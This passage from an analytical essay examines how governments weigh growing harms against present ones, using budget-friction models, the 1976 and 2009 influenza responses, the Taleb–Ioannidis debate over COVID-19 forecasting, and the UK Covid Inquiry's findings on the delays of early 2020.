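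Their evidence is the distribution of budget changes. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent influences of similar weight roughly follows a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner checked this by combining five irregular random quantities, each drawn 10,000 times. They measured the result's kurtosis, which reflects how much of the variation comes from extreme values and is 3 for a bell curve. Kurtosis was 2.94 when the quantities had equal weights, and rose to 5.65 when one had 80% of the weight, to imitate indicator lock.

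Real budgets look like the second case. From 1947 to 2003, most annual changes in US federal spending categories were small, but there were many more very large changes than a bell curve would predict. Other researchers have found the same pattern in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts.

Institutions add friction, because people have to bargain before they can act. In the simplest version of Jones and Baumgartner's model, the response R to a signal of strength S is

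R = bS − C

where b scales the response and C is the cost of reaching a decision. Nothing happens until bS exceeds C. If a ministry needs a signal of 5,000 deaths a week to overcome its friction, it will do nothing about the example disease for nearly 27 days. Halving the friction brings the decision forward by only one doubling time, or 3 days, although half as many people a week are then dying. Jones and Baumgartner consider a fixed cost unrealistic. Opponents may block a response while the signal is weak and join the bandwagon once it is strong, which makes the eventual jump larger.

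The shape of the budget data fits this account, but a growing harm could produce a similar pattern without any friction or neglect. A health budget that followed total weekly deaths from the two diseases in the example would rise by 3% in the first 15 days and nearly double in the next 15. Jones and Baumgartner argue that outside events cannot explain the overall pattern, because many separate influences should average out, but this argument is weaker when one fast-growing harm dominates the others. Large jumps also do not show that policymakers understood the danger earlier, since they may have been able to extrapolate the curve but never looked at it.

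### Attention that does not become policy

Even when a problem has everyone's attention, governments may not pass laws or spend money to address it. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) found in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* that friction in the United States, Belgium and Denmark increased at later stages of policymaking. Governments may therefore debate a growing harm well before they fund a response.

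In the model in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026), a working paper on climate disasters, a disaster leads voters to overestimate the risk of another one, so they want more action to limit climate change. But the disaster also destroys output and creates urgent repairs, which use up the money and administrative effort that new policy needs. If this drain outweighs the effect of voter demand, policy weakens while concern rises. A severe disaster can make the shortfall worse, because repair costs may keep rising after voters are already convinced. Since voters in the model overestimate the danger, underestimation cannot explain why policy falls short there.

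Galanis and colleagues illustrate this with the eight major storms that struck Western Europe in 1990. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had exceptionally many climate-related disasters that year by their own historical standards. Over the next decade, they passed fewer laws to limit climate change than 12 other Western European countries. Concern about global warming, meanwhile, tended to rise more in countries where the storms had done more economic damage.

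Galanis and colleagues do not present this as a test of their theory, and four countries would be too few for one. The choice of laws also weakens the illustration, because a Danish law on emissions does little to protect Denmark from storms unless other countries act too. The drain on resources is easier to believe for an epidemic, where the same hospitals and health officials must treat current patients while preparing for next month's.

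### How to tell the two views apart

If officials act sooner when they understand growth better but face the same incentives, then exponential growth bias was causing at least part of the delay. Experiments on the public cannot settle whether officials would do so, because the participants did not risk losing office.

Maor suggests experiments in which researchers vary a series of escalating warnings and watch how participants, preferably policymakers, respond. To separate the two views, researchers could show serving officials a harm that doubles every few days. Half would see its growth rate, and the other half would see its doubling time and the date it will overtake a familiar harm. All would face the same penalties for raising a false alarm and for acting late. The researchers would record each official's forecasts and the day they acted, since finding that both groups acted at the same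 time would mean little if the second group forecast no better. They could then give other officials the same information but remove the penalty for false alarms. If those officials acted sooner with equally good forecasts, incentives would be the cause. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on officials.

Outside the laboratory, incentives rarely stay the same when officials get better information. When a ministry publishes a better forecast, voters and journalists read it too, so faster action might come from public pressure rather than a minister's new understanding. Confidential briefings make it easier to separate these two causes, provided the records show what the officials expected and what they feared would happen if they acted.

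## The view that larger present harms should come first

On 24 January 2020, KFF Health News, an American health news service, advised readers to worry less about the new virus in Wuhan and more about influenza. Its article *Something Far Deadlier Than The Wuhan Virus Lurks Near You* compared 6,600 influenza deaths in the United States that season with 26 reported deaths from the new virus. William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine at Vanderbilt University, said there was "just no comparison" and called the risk from the coronavirus "trivial".

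Someone who reasons this way need not be misjudging growth or avoiding blame. A health service has limited staff and money, influenza will certainly kill thousands of people this winter, and a vaccine exists that fewer than half of American adults took the season before. Work on vaccination will almost certainly save lives, while work on a new virus will probably save nobody, because most outbreaks stay small. Novelty also attracts attention out of proportion to the harm. KFF Health News noted that measles had killed 5,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo in a year, more than twice as many as Ebola, and that few people had noticed. On this view, the commoner mistake is to neglect a large familiar harm for a small exciting one. (People who want present AI harms to come before speculative ones argue in much the same way.)

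### Where the influenza comparison failed

In January 2020, past outbreaks supported Schaffner's view. Two dangerous coronaviruses had emerged since 2002, and neither had become a lasting threat to the United States. City Journal made the same argument in early February, noting that SARS infected 8,098 people and killed 774 before health authorities stopped it, and that MERS had caused 2,494 cases and 858 deaths since 2012, mostly in Saudi Arabia. The new virus didn't look more contagious either. According to KFF Health News, each patient seemed to infect about two others, compared with two to four for SARS.

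But two outbreaks are weak evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from very few cases, gives a one in four chance that a third such virus would behave differently from the first two. That estimate is rough, but the chance is far from trivial. City Journal itself listed four influenza pandemics in the past century, the worst of which killed 50 million people.

City Journal also wrongly inferred from the new virus's similarity to the SARS virus that it would spread mainly in medical settings, and that the measures used against SARS would probably contain it outside China. The two viruses were genetically similar and entered human cells through the same receptor. But the SARS measures worked because most people who passed on that virus were visibly ill, so hospitals could find and isolate them. On 3 March, the epidemiologist Duszynski (2020) warned in *Why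 public health officials sound more worried about the COVID-19* that people without symptoms might transmit the new virus. Duszynski added that there was no vaccine and that everyone was thought to be susceptible, so the maximum toll could be far higher than influenza's.

Comparing the death counts was a separate mistake. In KFF Health News, the coronavirus count was only eight doublings below the influenza count, and the coronavirus deaths were in China while the influenza deaths were in the United States. The risk to Americans depended on whether the virus would spread in the United States, and the article acknowledged that nobody yet knew how easily it spread.

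City Journal's comparison used figures from about a week later: 10,000 American influenza deaths and 259 coronavirus deaths. In eight days the influenza toll had risen by about half, while the coronavirus toll had grown tenfold. Some of the tenfold rise may have come from Chinese authorities catching up on their records, but City Journal did not mention the rise. In late February the Californian broadcaster KQED was still comparing 16,000 influenza deaths with 60 confirmed American cases of the new virus.

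These articles were right that in January an American was much more likely to die of influenza than of the coronavirus, and their advice to get vaccinated against influenza was good in any case. Schaffner's mistake was to turn a fact about that week into a forecast by saying that the coronavirus "will be a blip on the horizon in comparison".

### The influenza alarms of 1976 and 2009

People who put present harms first can point to costly false alarms. In February 1976, American laboratories identified a new influenza virus, similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Blood tests showed it had spread to more than 200 of them. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insiders' account of what followed; Sencer was director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC). In March the government decided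 to offer everyone vaccination, at an estimated cost of $137 million. Starting that autumn, it vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks.

The pandemic never came, and nobody reported a related case outside Fort Dix. But some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* puts the number at 450, or one in 100,000 of those vaccinated. Some of them would have fallen ill anyway, but most epidemiologists concluded that cases were higher than normal. The government halted the campaign in December, and Sencer lost his CDC post in February. Discover also describes a lasting public backlash against influenza vaccination, so the false alarm may have made later warnings less effective.

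Sencer and Millar still think the government was right, because "it is better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction" when lives are at stake. Officials feared that if they waited for proof that the virus was spreading more widely, it would outpace any vaccination campaign. They also faced a deadline. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to begin their yearly slaughter of roosters, which would have halted production for several months.

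But the deadline applied only to making the vaccine. Harvey Fineberg, who co-wrote a 1978 study of the affair, argues in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization's *Swine flu of 1976* (2009) that the basic flaw was a single "go or no-go" decision to develop, produce, test and deliver it. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to use it. One member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested stockpiling it. The government could then have watched for new cases through the summer and autumn, found none, and left the vaccine in storage.

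The 2009 swine flu pandemic was much milder than governments had feared. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* reports 457 British deaths, compared with a worst case of 65,000. According to Williams (2010), more than half of the £1.2 billion went on preparations such as vaccine contracts, antiviral drugs and face masks, and an official review by Deirdre Hine still judged the response "proportionate and effective". The preparations were meant for a much worse pandemic. Hine (2010) notes in *The 2009 influenza pandemic* that the national planning framework had a worst case of 750,000 additional deaths.

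Later studies made the pandemic look more serious. By August 2010 the World Health Organization had received reports of 18,449 laboratory-confirmed deaths, far fewer than the usual estimates for seasonal influenza. But doctors test only a minority of people who die of influenza, and the seasonal estimates come from statistical models that include untested deaths. In *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project*, Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2013) applied the same kind of model to pandemic and seasonal deaths. They estimated 123,000 to 203,000 respiratory deaths from the pandemic virus in 2009, and 148,000 to 249,000 in an average influenza season.

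The pandemic also killed younger people than seasonal flu usually does. Between 62% and 85% of those who died were under 65, compared with 19% in an ordinary season. Viboud, Miller and colleagues (2010) estimated in *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* that Americans lost between 334,000 and 1,973,000 years of life to the pandemic. The low end is comparable to a typical severe flu season, and the high end to the 1968 pandemic. *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality* found that the pandemic caused fewer than a third as many deaths in the Netherlands as an average flu season (612 against 1,956), but nearly as many years of life lost (15,845 against 17,908).

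The 2009 pandemic was about as deadly worldwide as a normal influenza season, but worse for younger people. It was close to a false alarm in much of Europe but not in Mexico or Argentina. Simonsen and colleagues found death rates almost 20 times as high in several countries in the Americas as in most European ones. The vaccine came too late to explain the low toll in 2009.

### Fear of vivid harms

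If fear regularly pushes governments into such responses, the case for putting present harms first extends beyond these two examples. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how this could happen. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In an availability cascade, a striking event gets people talking about a risk. Others adopt the same belief because they know little about the risk themselves, and still others keep their doubts quiet to avoid disapproval. The belief seems more plausible as more people express it, and politicians respond to the pressure.

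Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a buried chemical dump. In 1978 alarming news stories and a residents' campaign led the state's health commissioner to declare an emergency. The state agreed to relocate 239 families, and two years later President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more. Officials who questioned the danger risked fierce criticism. Congress then passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites across the country, and had allocated $13.6 billion for this work by 1994. Yet follow-up studies by the state health department found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

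Not all of that money was wasted, since Superfund also paid to clean up other sites and the Environmental Protection Agency had begun drafting the law before the publicity. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They also picked their cases to illustrate overreaction, so the cases show that cascades happen but not how often they mislead. A cascade can also spread reassurance. If respected doctors call a virus trivial, an official who disagrees may keep quiet for fear of looking hysterical.

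Fear can also make a familiar harm worse. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2006) studied "dread risks", unlikely events that kill many people at once. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans flew less. Over the next 12 months there were 1,505 more fatal road crashes than previous years' figures would predict. By his estimate, these crashes killed about 1,595 people, six times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes.

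Other researchers dispute the size of this effect and whether it exists. Su, Tran and colleagues, in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, reanalysed the data for the first three months and found no significant national increase in miles driven or road deaths, but they did find a regional effect, which they linked to stress among people living closer to the attacks. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, allowed for weather, road conditions and trends over time, and reached a higher estimate than Gigerenzer's, of up to 2,300 deaths. An increase seems likely, but national totals cannot show that the people who died would otherwise have flown, or that they avoided flying because of fear rather than airport queues. Dread also does not always have this effect. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they did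 not drive more and road deaths fell.

Sunstein and Gigerenzer applied their theories to COVID-19 while it was spreading. On 28 February 2020, Sunstein argued in Bloomberg Opinion that many people were more afraid than they had reason to be, because strong emotions make people ignore probabilities. He cited an experiment in which people would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. He recommended telling people that their risk of infection was much lower than their risk of catching influenza. This advice works for a risk that stays the same, but a one in a million chance of infection that doubles every three days grows to about one in a thousand in a month.

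In a column in The Japan Times on 21 March 2020, Gigerenzer cited 2009 as a warning against overreaction and said that seasonal influenza had killed "orders of magnitude more people than swine flu" that year. The estimates by Simonsen and colleagues show nowhere near that large a difference. Gigerenzer knew a great deal about how people misjudge risk, but he could not determine from a theory of excessive fear whether the fear in 2020 was excessive.

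### When waiting pays

A better argument for holding back is that an institution may soon know more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed development that permanently destroys a natural area. They showed that when a decision-maker expects to learn more, keeping the choice open has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. With a growing harm, though, acting and waiting can both close off choices. A government cannot take back a vaccination, but if it waits it may lose the chance to stop an outbreak cheaply.

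Suppose that acting now costs 10 units, that the risk has a 0.1 probability of being real, and that the cost of acting grows fivefold each week. Suppose also that ignoring a real risk would do far more damage than any of the costs considered here, so an institution that learns the risk is real will always act.

If the institution acts today, it pays 10 whether or not the risk is real. If it waits a week for a definite answer, it pays 50 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so the expected cost is 5. If the answer takes two weeks, acting costs 250 and the expected cost is 25. Waiting for the answer is therefore better than acting now if it takes one week, but worse if it takes two.

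More generally, let C be the cost of acting now, p the probability that the risk is real, and d the time in which the cost of acting doubles. The expected cost of waiting a time t for a definite answer is p · C · 2^(t/d), which is less than C only if

t < d · log₂(1/p)

This has the same form as the overtaking time, with 1/p in place of the ratio between the two harms. The table gives the longest wait that is worthwhile. (Fivefold growth a week is close to doubling every 3 days.)

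| Probability that the risk is real | Cost doubles every 3 days | Cost doubles every 30 days | Cost doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 days | 30 days | 2 years |
| 10% | 10 days | 100 days | 6.6 years |
| 1% | 20 days | 199 days | 13 years |

Waiting is worthwhile only if information arrives faster than the harm grows. If a harm doubles every 3 days and has a probability of 10%, the information has to arrive within 10 days, but death registrations in England and Wales lag by 11 days. If a harm doubles every two years, an agency could commission several studies before deciding.

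The example favors waiting because it assumes that the answer will be definite and will arrive on a known date. It also assumes that someone can estimate p, which is often impossible with a new threat. The case for precaution under extreme uncertainty starts from that difficulty.

But it understates the case for waiting, since it treats acting as all or nothing. Suppose the institution could pay 1 now to keep the cost of acting at 10 for the next two weeks. The expected cost would then be 1 plus a tenth of 10, or 2, which is lower than for any of the other choices. Making the 1976 vaccine without giving it to anyone would have been a step of this kind.

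### Whether underreaction is the normal error

The false alarms and the research on fear show that institutions don't always do too little, but not that overreaction is more common, because nobody has a fair sample of warnings. Kuran and Sunstein chose mistaken scares. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports mostly cover cases where nobody took preventive action despite early warnings.

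For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called regulation of a minor or non-existent risk. According to Dialogue Earth, only four were false alarms, about a third involved a real risk, and another third remained undecided. Critics of regulation therefore seem to call regulations false alarms too readily. But the study started from disputed regulations, not all warnings, so it cannot be used to estimate the share of warnings that prove false. It also leaves out the dangers that regulators missed.

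Even a reliable count of false alarms would not settle the matter, because one kind of error can do far more harm than the other. Suppose an institution receives ten separate warnings, each with a 10% chance of being real. Acting on a warning costs 10 and prevents the harm, while ignoring a real one costs 200. Acting on all ten costs 100, and ignoring them all costs 200 on average. The institution should act every time, although about nine of its ten responses will look like overreactions afterwards. Fineberg compares the critic of such a policy to someone who advises against insuring a house this year because it won't burn down. That is bad advice even though the house probably won't burn down.

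Much of this literature also concerns harms that do not multiply, such as waste dumps and hijackings. Influenza can multiply, but the two cases here are one outbreak that died out and one pandemic that was mild in some countries and severe in others. These cases justify caution about expensive measures that a government cannot undo, such as vaccinating a whole population before the virus has spread beyond one army base. They give much less reason to delay cheap preparations, or to set a growing harm aside because influenza has killed more people so far.

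## The view that harms which multiply need early action under uncertainty

On 26 January 2020, three researchers urged governments to restrict travel because of the new coronavirus. Two days earlier, KFF Health News had advised Americans to worry more about influenza. Both sides knew that the coronavirus had killed very few people so far, but the researchers thought this was nearly irrelevant because, in their view, the current toll of a harm that multiplies is a poor guide to its future toll.

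### Harms that add and harms that multiply

A car crash in one town does not cause crashes in the next. If a country expects 30,000 crash deaths a year and they happen independently, chance alone will typically move the total by about 170, or less than 1%. Last year's figure is therefore a very good forecast of this year's, and the total will not double unless the roads or the way people drive changes.

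Infections cause other infections, so next month's cases depend on how fast the current ones multiply. Of two outbreaks that have each killed 26 people, one can end at 50 deaths and the other at five million. The average death toll of past outbreaks doesn't help much in predicting the outcome, because it combines many outbreaks that died out with a few enormous ones and is typical of neither kind.

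(Influenza also passes from person to person. Its toll is fairly steady because many people have some immunity from earlier infections or vaccines, and it can jump when a strain appears that few people can resist, as in 1918.)

*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) calls car crashes an additive risk and contagion a multiplicative one. It responds to the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who had compared COVID-19 with driving. He and two colleagues calculated that in 17 of 24 badly hit places, people under 65 ran about the same daily risk of dying of COVID-19 as of dying on a drive of 13 to 101 miles. Taleb and colleagues dispute the figure, but their main point is that even a correct figure for one person would mislead a government, because an infected person can infect others, while a driver's death does not make the neighbours more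 likely to crash.

Uncertainty about the growth rate raises the expected harm. Suppose a new harm kills 10 people a week, and its doubling time is equally likely to be 3 days or 6. By day 30 the weekly toll will be either 10,240 or 320, which averages 5,280. A planner who averages the two growth rates gets a doubling time of 4 days and a forecast of about 1,810, about a third of the true average. A ceiling on weekly deaths weakens this effect and can eventually reverse it. If the harm levels off at 5,000 deaths a week, the planner's forecast is still too low on day 30 but too high by day 60.

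### The note of 26 January 2020

When Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) published *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, China had restricted travel for tens of millions of people, and many other countries had already found cases. They warned that early figures would make the virus look less dangerous than it was. A small sample will usually miss the few patients who infect many others, so the estimated number of infections per patient comes out too low. Deaths lag behind cases, so the fatality rate also looks too low. Nobody knew whether people without symptoms could spread the virus, and if they could, airport temperature checks would miss them.

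Norman and colleagues therefore recommended limiting people's movements early in an outbreak, especially while little was known about the virus. They expected isolating patients and tracing their contacts to fail once infections were widespread.

Much of this was right. The virus was spreading faster than early estimates suggested, and people without symptoms were passing it on. But Norman and colleagues went too far in claiming that practically all the uncertainty pointed towards a worse outcome, because early counts also miss mild infections, which makes a disease look deadlier than it is. They also did not estimate what the restrictions would cost or say when governments should lift them.

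They also made a more sweeping argument about ruin. If each pandemic has a probability q of wiping out humanity, the chance of surviving n pandemics is

(1 − q)^n

which falls towards zero as n grows. With q at 1%, it is 37% after 100 pandemics. Norman and colleagues conclude that societies must never accept such a risk, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply to it. But the formula gives the same eventual result for any constant q, however tiny, so a government still has to ask how large q is. The Black Death killed about a third of the people then alive, and humanity survived. The case for early action does not need extinction, though. Several million deaths are reason enough.

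### Deaths in past epidemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) tried to measure how extreme epidemics can be. They listed 72 epidemics that each killed at least about 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, and used the midpoint of the range when historians' estimates differed. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the average was 4.9 million.

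A distribution has a fat tail when events many times larger than usual are rare, but common enough to dominate the total. Height has a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. In the list of epidemics, the Black Death accounts for 39% of all deaths, and together with the Plague of Justinian and the influenza of 1918 it accounts for nearly three-quarters.

Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve to the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. Far out in a fat tail, the probability that an epidemic kills at least x people is roughly proportional to

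x^(−1/ξ)

where a larger ξ (the Greek letter xi) means a fatter tail. They estimated ξ at 1.62. At that value, of the epidemics that reach any given large size, nearly a quarter also reach ten times that size.

If ξ is 1 or more, the formula has no finite average, because ever larger epidemics keep pulling the average up. But no disease can kill more people than there are, so Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale until the world's population corresponded to infinity, fitted the curve on that scale, and converted the result back. This gave an average of 7 million deaths, up from 4.9 million for the 72 recorded epidemics, because that list probably lacks the worst that could happen. An institution that prepares for the median epidemic prepares for one about 90 times smaller than the 7 million average.

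The estimate of ξ has a standard error of 0.52, which implies a 95% range of about 0.6 to 2.6, including values that give a finite average. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same list and found that a log-normal curve, whose average is always finite, fitted it just as well. The data supported Cirillo and Taleb's kind of curve only for the 21 largest epidemics. The choice of curve matters for the theory but makes little difference to a health ministry, because even when Corral's curve is capped at the world's population, its average is more than a hundred times its median.

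Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, object to the list of epidemics. They think thousands of epidemics may have killed more than 1,000 people and that historians recorded only the most famous. The list has no epidemic originating in sub-Saharan Africa before HIV/AIDS. Taleb and colleagues answer that the focus on extremes is deliberate. They also say that random selections of 30 epidemics from the list give similar results, but those selections would have any bias that the full list has.

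Cirillo and Taleb show that an epidemic that becomes large can become enormous, but because their list omits small epidemics, they don't show how often a small outbreak becomes large. Adding the missing epidemics would hardly change the shape of the curve above 200,000 deaths, but it would change the estimated chance that a new outbreak reaches that size. SARS and MERS, the closest precedents for the new coronavirus, are not on the list because each killed fewer than 1,000 people.

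### The exchange between Ioannidis and Taleb

The best-known case against acting on poor data is *A fiasco in the making* (Ioannidis, 2020), an opinion piece published on 17 March. Ioannidis wrote that countries were testing so few people that they could be missing infections by a factor of three or 300. The only closed population tested in full was aboard the Diamond Princess cruise ship, where 7 of about 700 infected people had died. Adjusting for age and other uncertainties, he estimated that between 0.05% and 1% of infected Americans would die. At the bottom of that range, COVID-19 would be less deadly than seasonal influenza, and locking down the world might be "totally irrational". He asked governments to regularly test random samples of the population.

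Ioannidis also described a scenario with 10,000 American deaths, few enough to go unnoticed among deaths from flu-like illness. He used a fatality rate of 0.3%, from the middle of his range. The total was low because he assumed that only 1% of Americans would catch the virus, and he gave no reason why the spread should stop there. If 60% caught it, as in his pessimistic scenario for the world, the same fatality rate would mean about 600,000 deaths. He asked whether it was realistic or "bad science fiction" to expect the 68 American deaths so far to increase tenfold four times, to 680,000. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* puts the eventual number above one million. Ioannidis could not have known this in March, but not knowing where the growth would stop gave him no reason to assume it would stop early.

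That June, the International Institute of Forecasters, a society of forecasting researchers, arranged for Ioannidis and Taleb to publish opposing statements at the same time and then answer each other at length. The institute's *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) describes Taleb as wanting all efforts to go into stopping the spread, whatever the forecasts, and Ioannidis as wanting more reliable information before governments made decisions worth many billions of dollars.

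Taleb and colleagues accused Ioannidis of the "delay fallacy", the idea that because we will know more later, we should decide nothing now. Ioannidis and colleagues called this a distortion. He had supported lockdowns in interviews that March, and they accepted immediate precautions as legitimate until better data arrived. They opposed prolonging a lockdown without weighing its harms, and compared doing so to paying more for fire insurance than the house is worth.

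Critics of early precautions had good examples of ones that backfired. Forecasters warned that New York might need up to 140,000 hospital beds. On 10 April, when the number of intensive care patients fell for the first time, the state had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. Preparing for the larger number led hospitals to postpone other treatment and send infected patients to nursing homes, where many residents were extremely vulnerable. Taleb and colleagues reply that nobody can judge a forecast by its accuracy if it prompted people to change the outcome. That is true, but this argument would excuse any alarming forecast, however bad. Reassuring forecasts failed too. In April Ioannidis endorsed an estimate of fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season, and later published what he called "a fool's confession" about it.

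The two sides disagreed less about policy than their insults suggested. Both favoured masks, fewer large gatherings and less travel. Taleb and colleagues regarded lockdowns as a consequence of failing to quarantine travellers earlier, but thought they could help temporarily. Ioannidis and colleagues accepted short lockdowns under great uncertainty. They still disagreed about how much evidence would justify ending expensive measures. *WHO's pandemic response recommendations after COVID-19* takes a similar middle position, that early precautions may have been justified but governments should have adapted them better as information improved.

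### Risks of acting and of not acting

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, had already raised a more general objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Regulation, inaction and everything in between all create risks, so Sunstein argued that these versions forbid every option and give no guidance.

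This is a serious problem for Taleb and colleagues, who demand "evidence of no harm" where a multiplying risk threatens survival. No government had evidence that closing schools or stopping travel would do no harm. Taleb and colleagues could reply that the side effects of such measures only add up, while an outbreak multiplies. That is often true, but some side effects are themselves contagious diseases. Ioannidis and colleagues cite a projection that prolonged lockdowns could cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths between 2020 and 2025, and warn that interrupted vaccination could bring back measles. A government therefore has to compare the worst cases of acting and of not acting.

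Sunstein later defended a limited form of precaution in *Averting Catastrophe*. He argues that when officials cannot assign probabilities and the worst case is disastrous, they may need to follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In January 2020, this rule would have favoured a short quarantine for travellers, since its worst outcome was far milder than an uncontrolled pandemic. The rule is less helpful for deciding on a year-long lockdown, because it is hard to say how bad the lockdown's worst outcome could be.

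### What narrows the rule

Almost any new thing could in principle multiply, so a rule that called for action whenever nobody could rule out exponential growth would cover every new cold virus and imported plant. Ioannidis and colleagues expect better detection to produce more "epidemic incidentalomas", named after the often harmless lumps that doctors find while looking for something else. Taleb and colleagues agree that some risk claims are frivolous, and limit their rule to systemic risks that multiply. That class is still large, but three further conditions make it manageable.

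Before an institution acts early on the grounds that a harm multiplies, someone should be able to explain how each case produces more and show that this is happening. By late January 2020, each Covid-19 patient was infecting about two others. The chemicals buried at Love Canal frightened people but could not multiply. However, an institution that insists on this condition will be slow to respond to a spreading harm that nobody understands yet.

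For early action to be justified, waiting should also risk losing an option. A government may be able to stop an outbreak while it is confined to one city, but not after it has reached every continent. If the government could deal with the harm just as easily next year, it should usually spend the year learning more.

Finally, the first steps should do little harm and be reversible. Suppose that one in 100 new outbreaks would kill a million people and the rest would kill nobody, and that an early measure would prevent a fifth of the deaths. The measure would save an average of 2,000 lives per outbreak. If its side effects killed 3,000 people each time, it would not be worth taking, even against an outbreak that might kill a million people. A step is reversible in practice only if somebody will reverse it, which is a good reason to give each measure an end date and require new evidence to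 renew it.

By these standards, Norman and colleagues had a strong case for acting in January 2020. The virus was spreading by a known route, and the chance to contain it was disappearing. Their remedy was less clearly justified, because travel restrictions cause little disruption only if they are short or narrow, and the note did not limit their length or scope.

### Three questions that divide the four views

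People who put present harms first doubt that an institution can recognise early which harms will keep growing. Those who favour early action reply that knowing how a harm spreads is enough to justify cheap steps, even without a good forecast. Each side could be right about different harms, since a biologist may know much more about where an invasive plant can grow than an epidemiologist knows about a new virus.

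They also disagree about whether early action is still cheaper after counting false alarms. Taleb and colleagues say that prevention costs orders of magnitude less than cure, but their comparison covers a pandemic that happened and leaves out what institutions would spend on outbreaks that come to nothing. Settling this requires records of unnecessary responses as well as successful ones.

Institutions that acted late may have failed to understand how the harm was growing, or they may have understood it and still failed to act. Forecasts, meeting minutes and the dates of decisions can help show which happened.

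## What delay cost in the first months of COVID-19

Britain has an unusually full record of what its officials expected in early 2020 and when they acted. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, collected minutes, emails and briefing papers and questioned ministers in public. In November 2025 Hallett concluded that the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had all acted too late, and gave an estimate of the deaths that one week of delay had caused. Statisticians have since disputed the estimate.

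### January and February 2020

Some British scientists were worried very early. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that around 8 January he received a report from Wuhan's health authority which seemed to contain evidence of a pandemic already under way. He contacted Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. Thailand reported the first case outside China on 13 January (parliamentary report quoted in Lowry, 2021, *Truth and untruth about the origins of COVID-19*). The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a group of outside experts who advise the British government in a crisis, first met on 22 January (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*).

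The World Health Organization's emergency committee was divided on 22 and 23 January, and the WHO did not declare an international public health emergency, its highest level of alert, until 30 January. By then, countries outside China had found fewer than 100 cases and no deaths. The WHO issued non-binding advice with the declaration. It said that countries could still interrupt the spread by finding cases early, isolating them and tracing their contacts. It also advised against restricting travel, although Norman and colleagues had urged restrictions four days earlier.

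Hallett thinks the threat should have been clear by the end of January. By then, thousands of cases had been identified in China and about a hundred in the rest of the world. Her executive summary, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), mistakenly says the thousands were outside China, but her argument doesn't depend on that error. British advisers knew that the virus had spread beyond China, and that China had far more serious cases than it was reporting.

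Hallett calls February "a lost month". The prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair COBR, the government's crisis committee, until 2 March. Neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the mid-February school holiday. The Welsh Cabinet did not discuss the virus before 25 February, and as late as 24 and 25 February ministers in Northern Ireland and Scotland were taking it under "any other business". (Taiwan had been checking passengers from Wuhan since 31 December.)

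Advisers had already told ministers that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. According to the executive summary, ministers failed to see that this case was becoming more likely. The summary attributes Johnson's slowness to optimism that the virus would amount to nothing, scepticism after earlier disease scares, and other priorities. The Cabinet Office and the health department had also assured him that the country's pandemic plans were robust, but the plans were for influenza, and the system for testing people and tracing their contacts was far too small. A prime minister who believed these assurances had little reason to hurry, even if he understood how fast an epidemic can grow.

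### What the government could see in March

On 3 March, when the UK had 39 confirmed cases, the government published a plan to contain the virus and, if that failed, to delay its spread. SAGE advised against restrictions until the epidemic was nearer its peak. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, a modelling study from that spring, helps to explain the reasoning. It first tested 12-week measures that began six weeks before the peak. If people will tolerate restrictions for only 12 weeks, and restrictions can only slow an epidemic, then a government that starts too early uses up those weeks while few people are infected.

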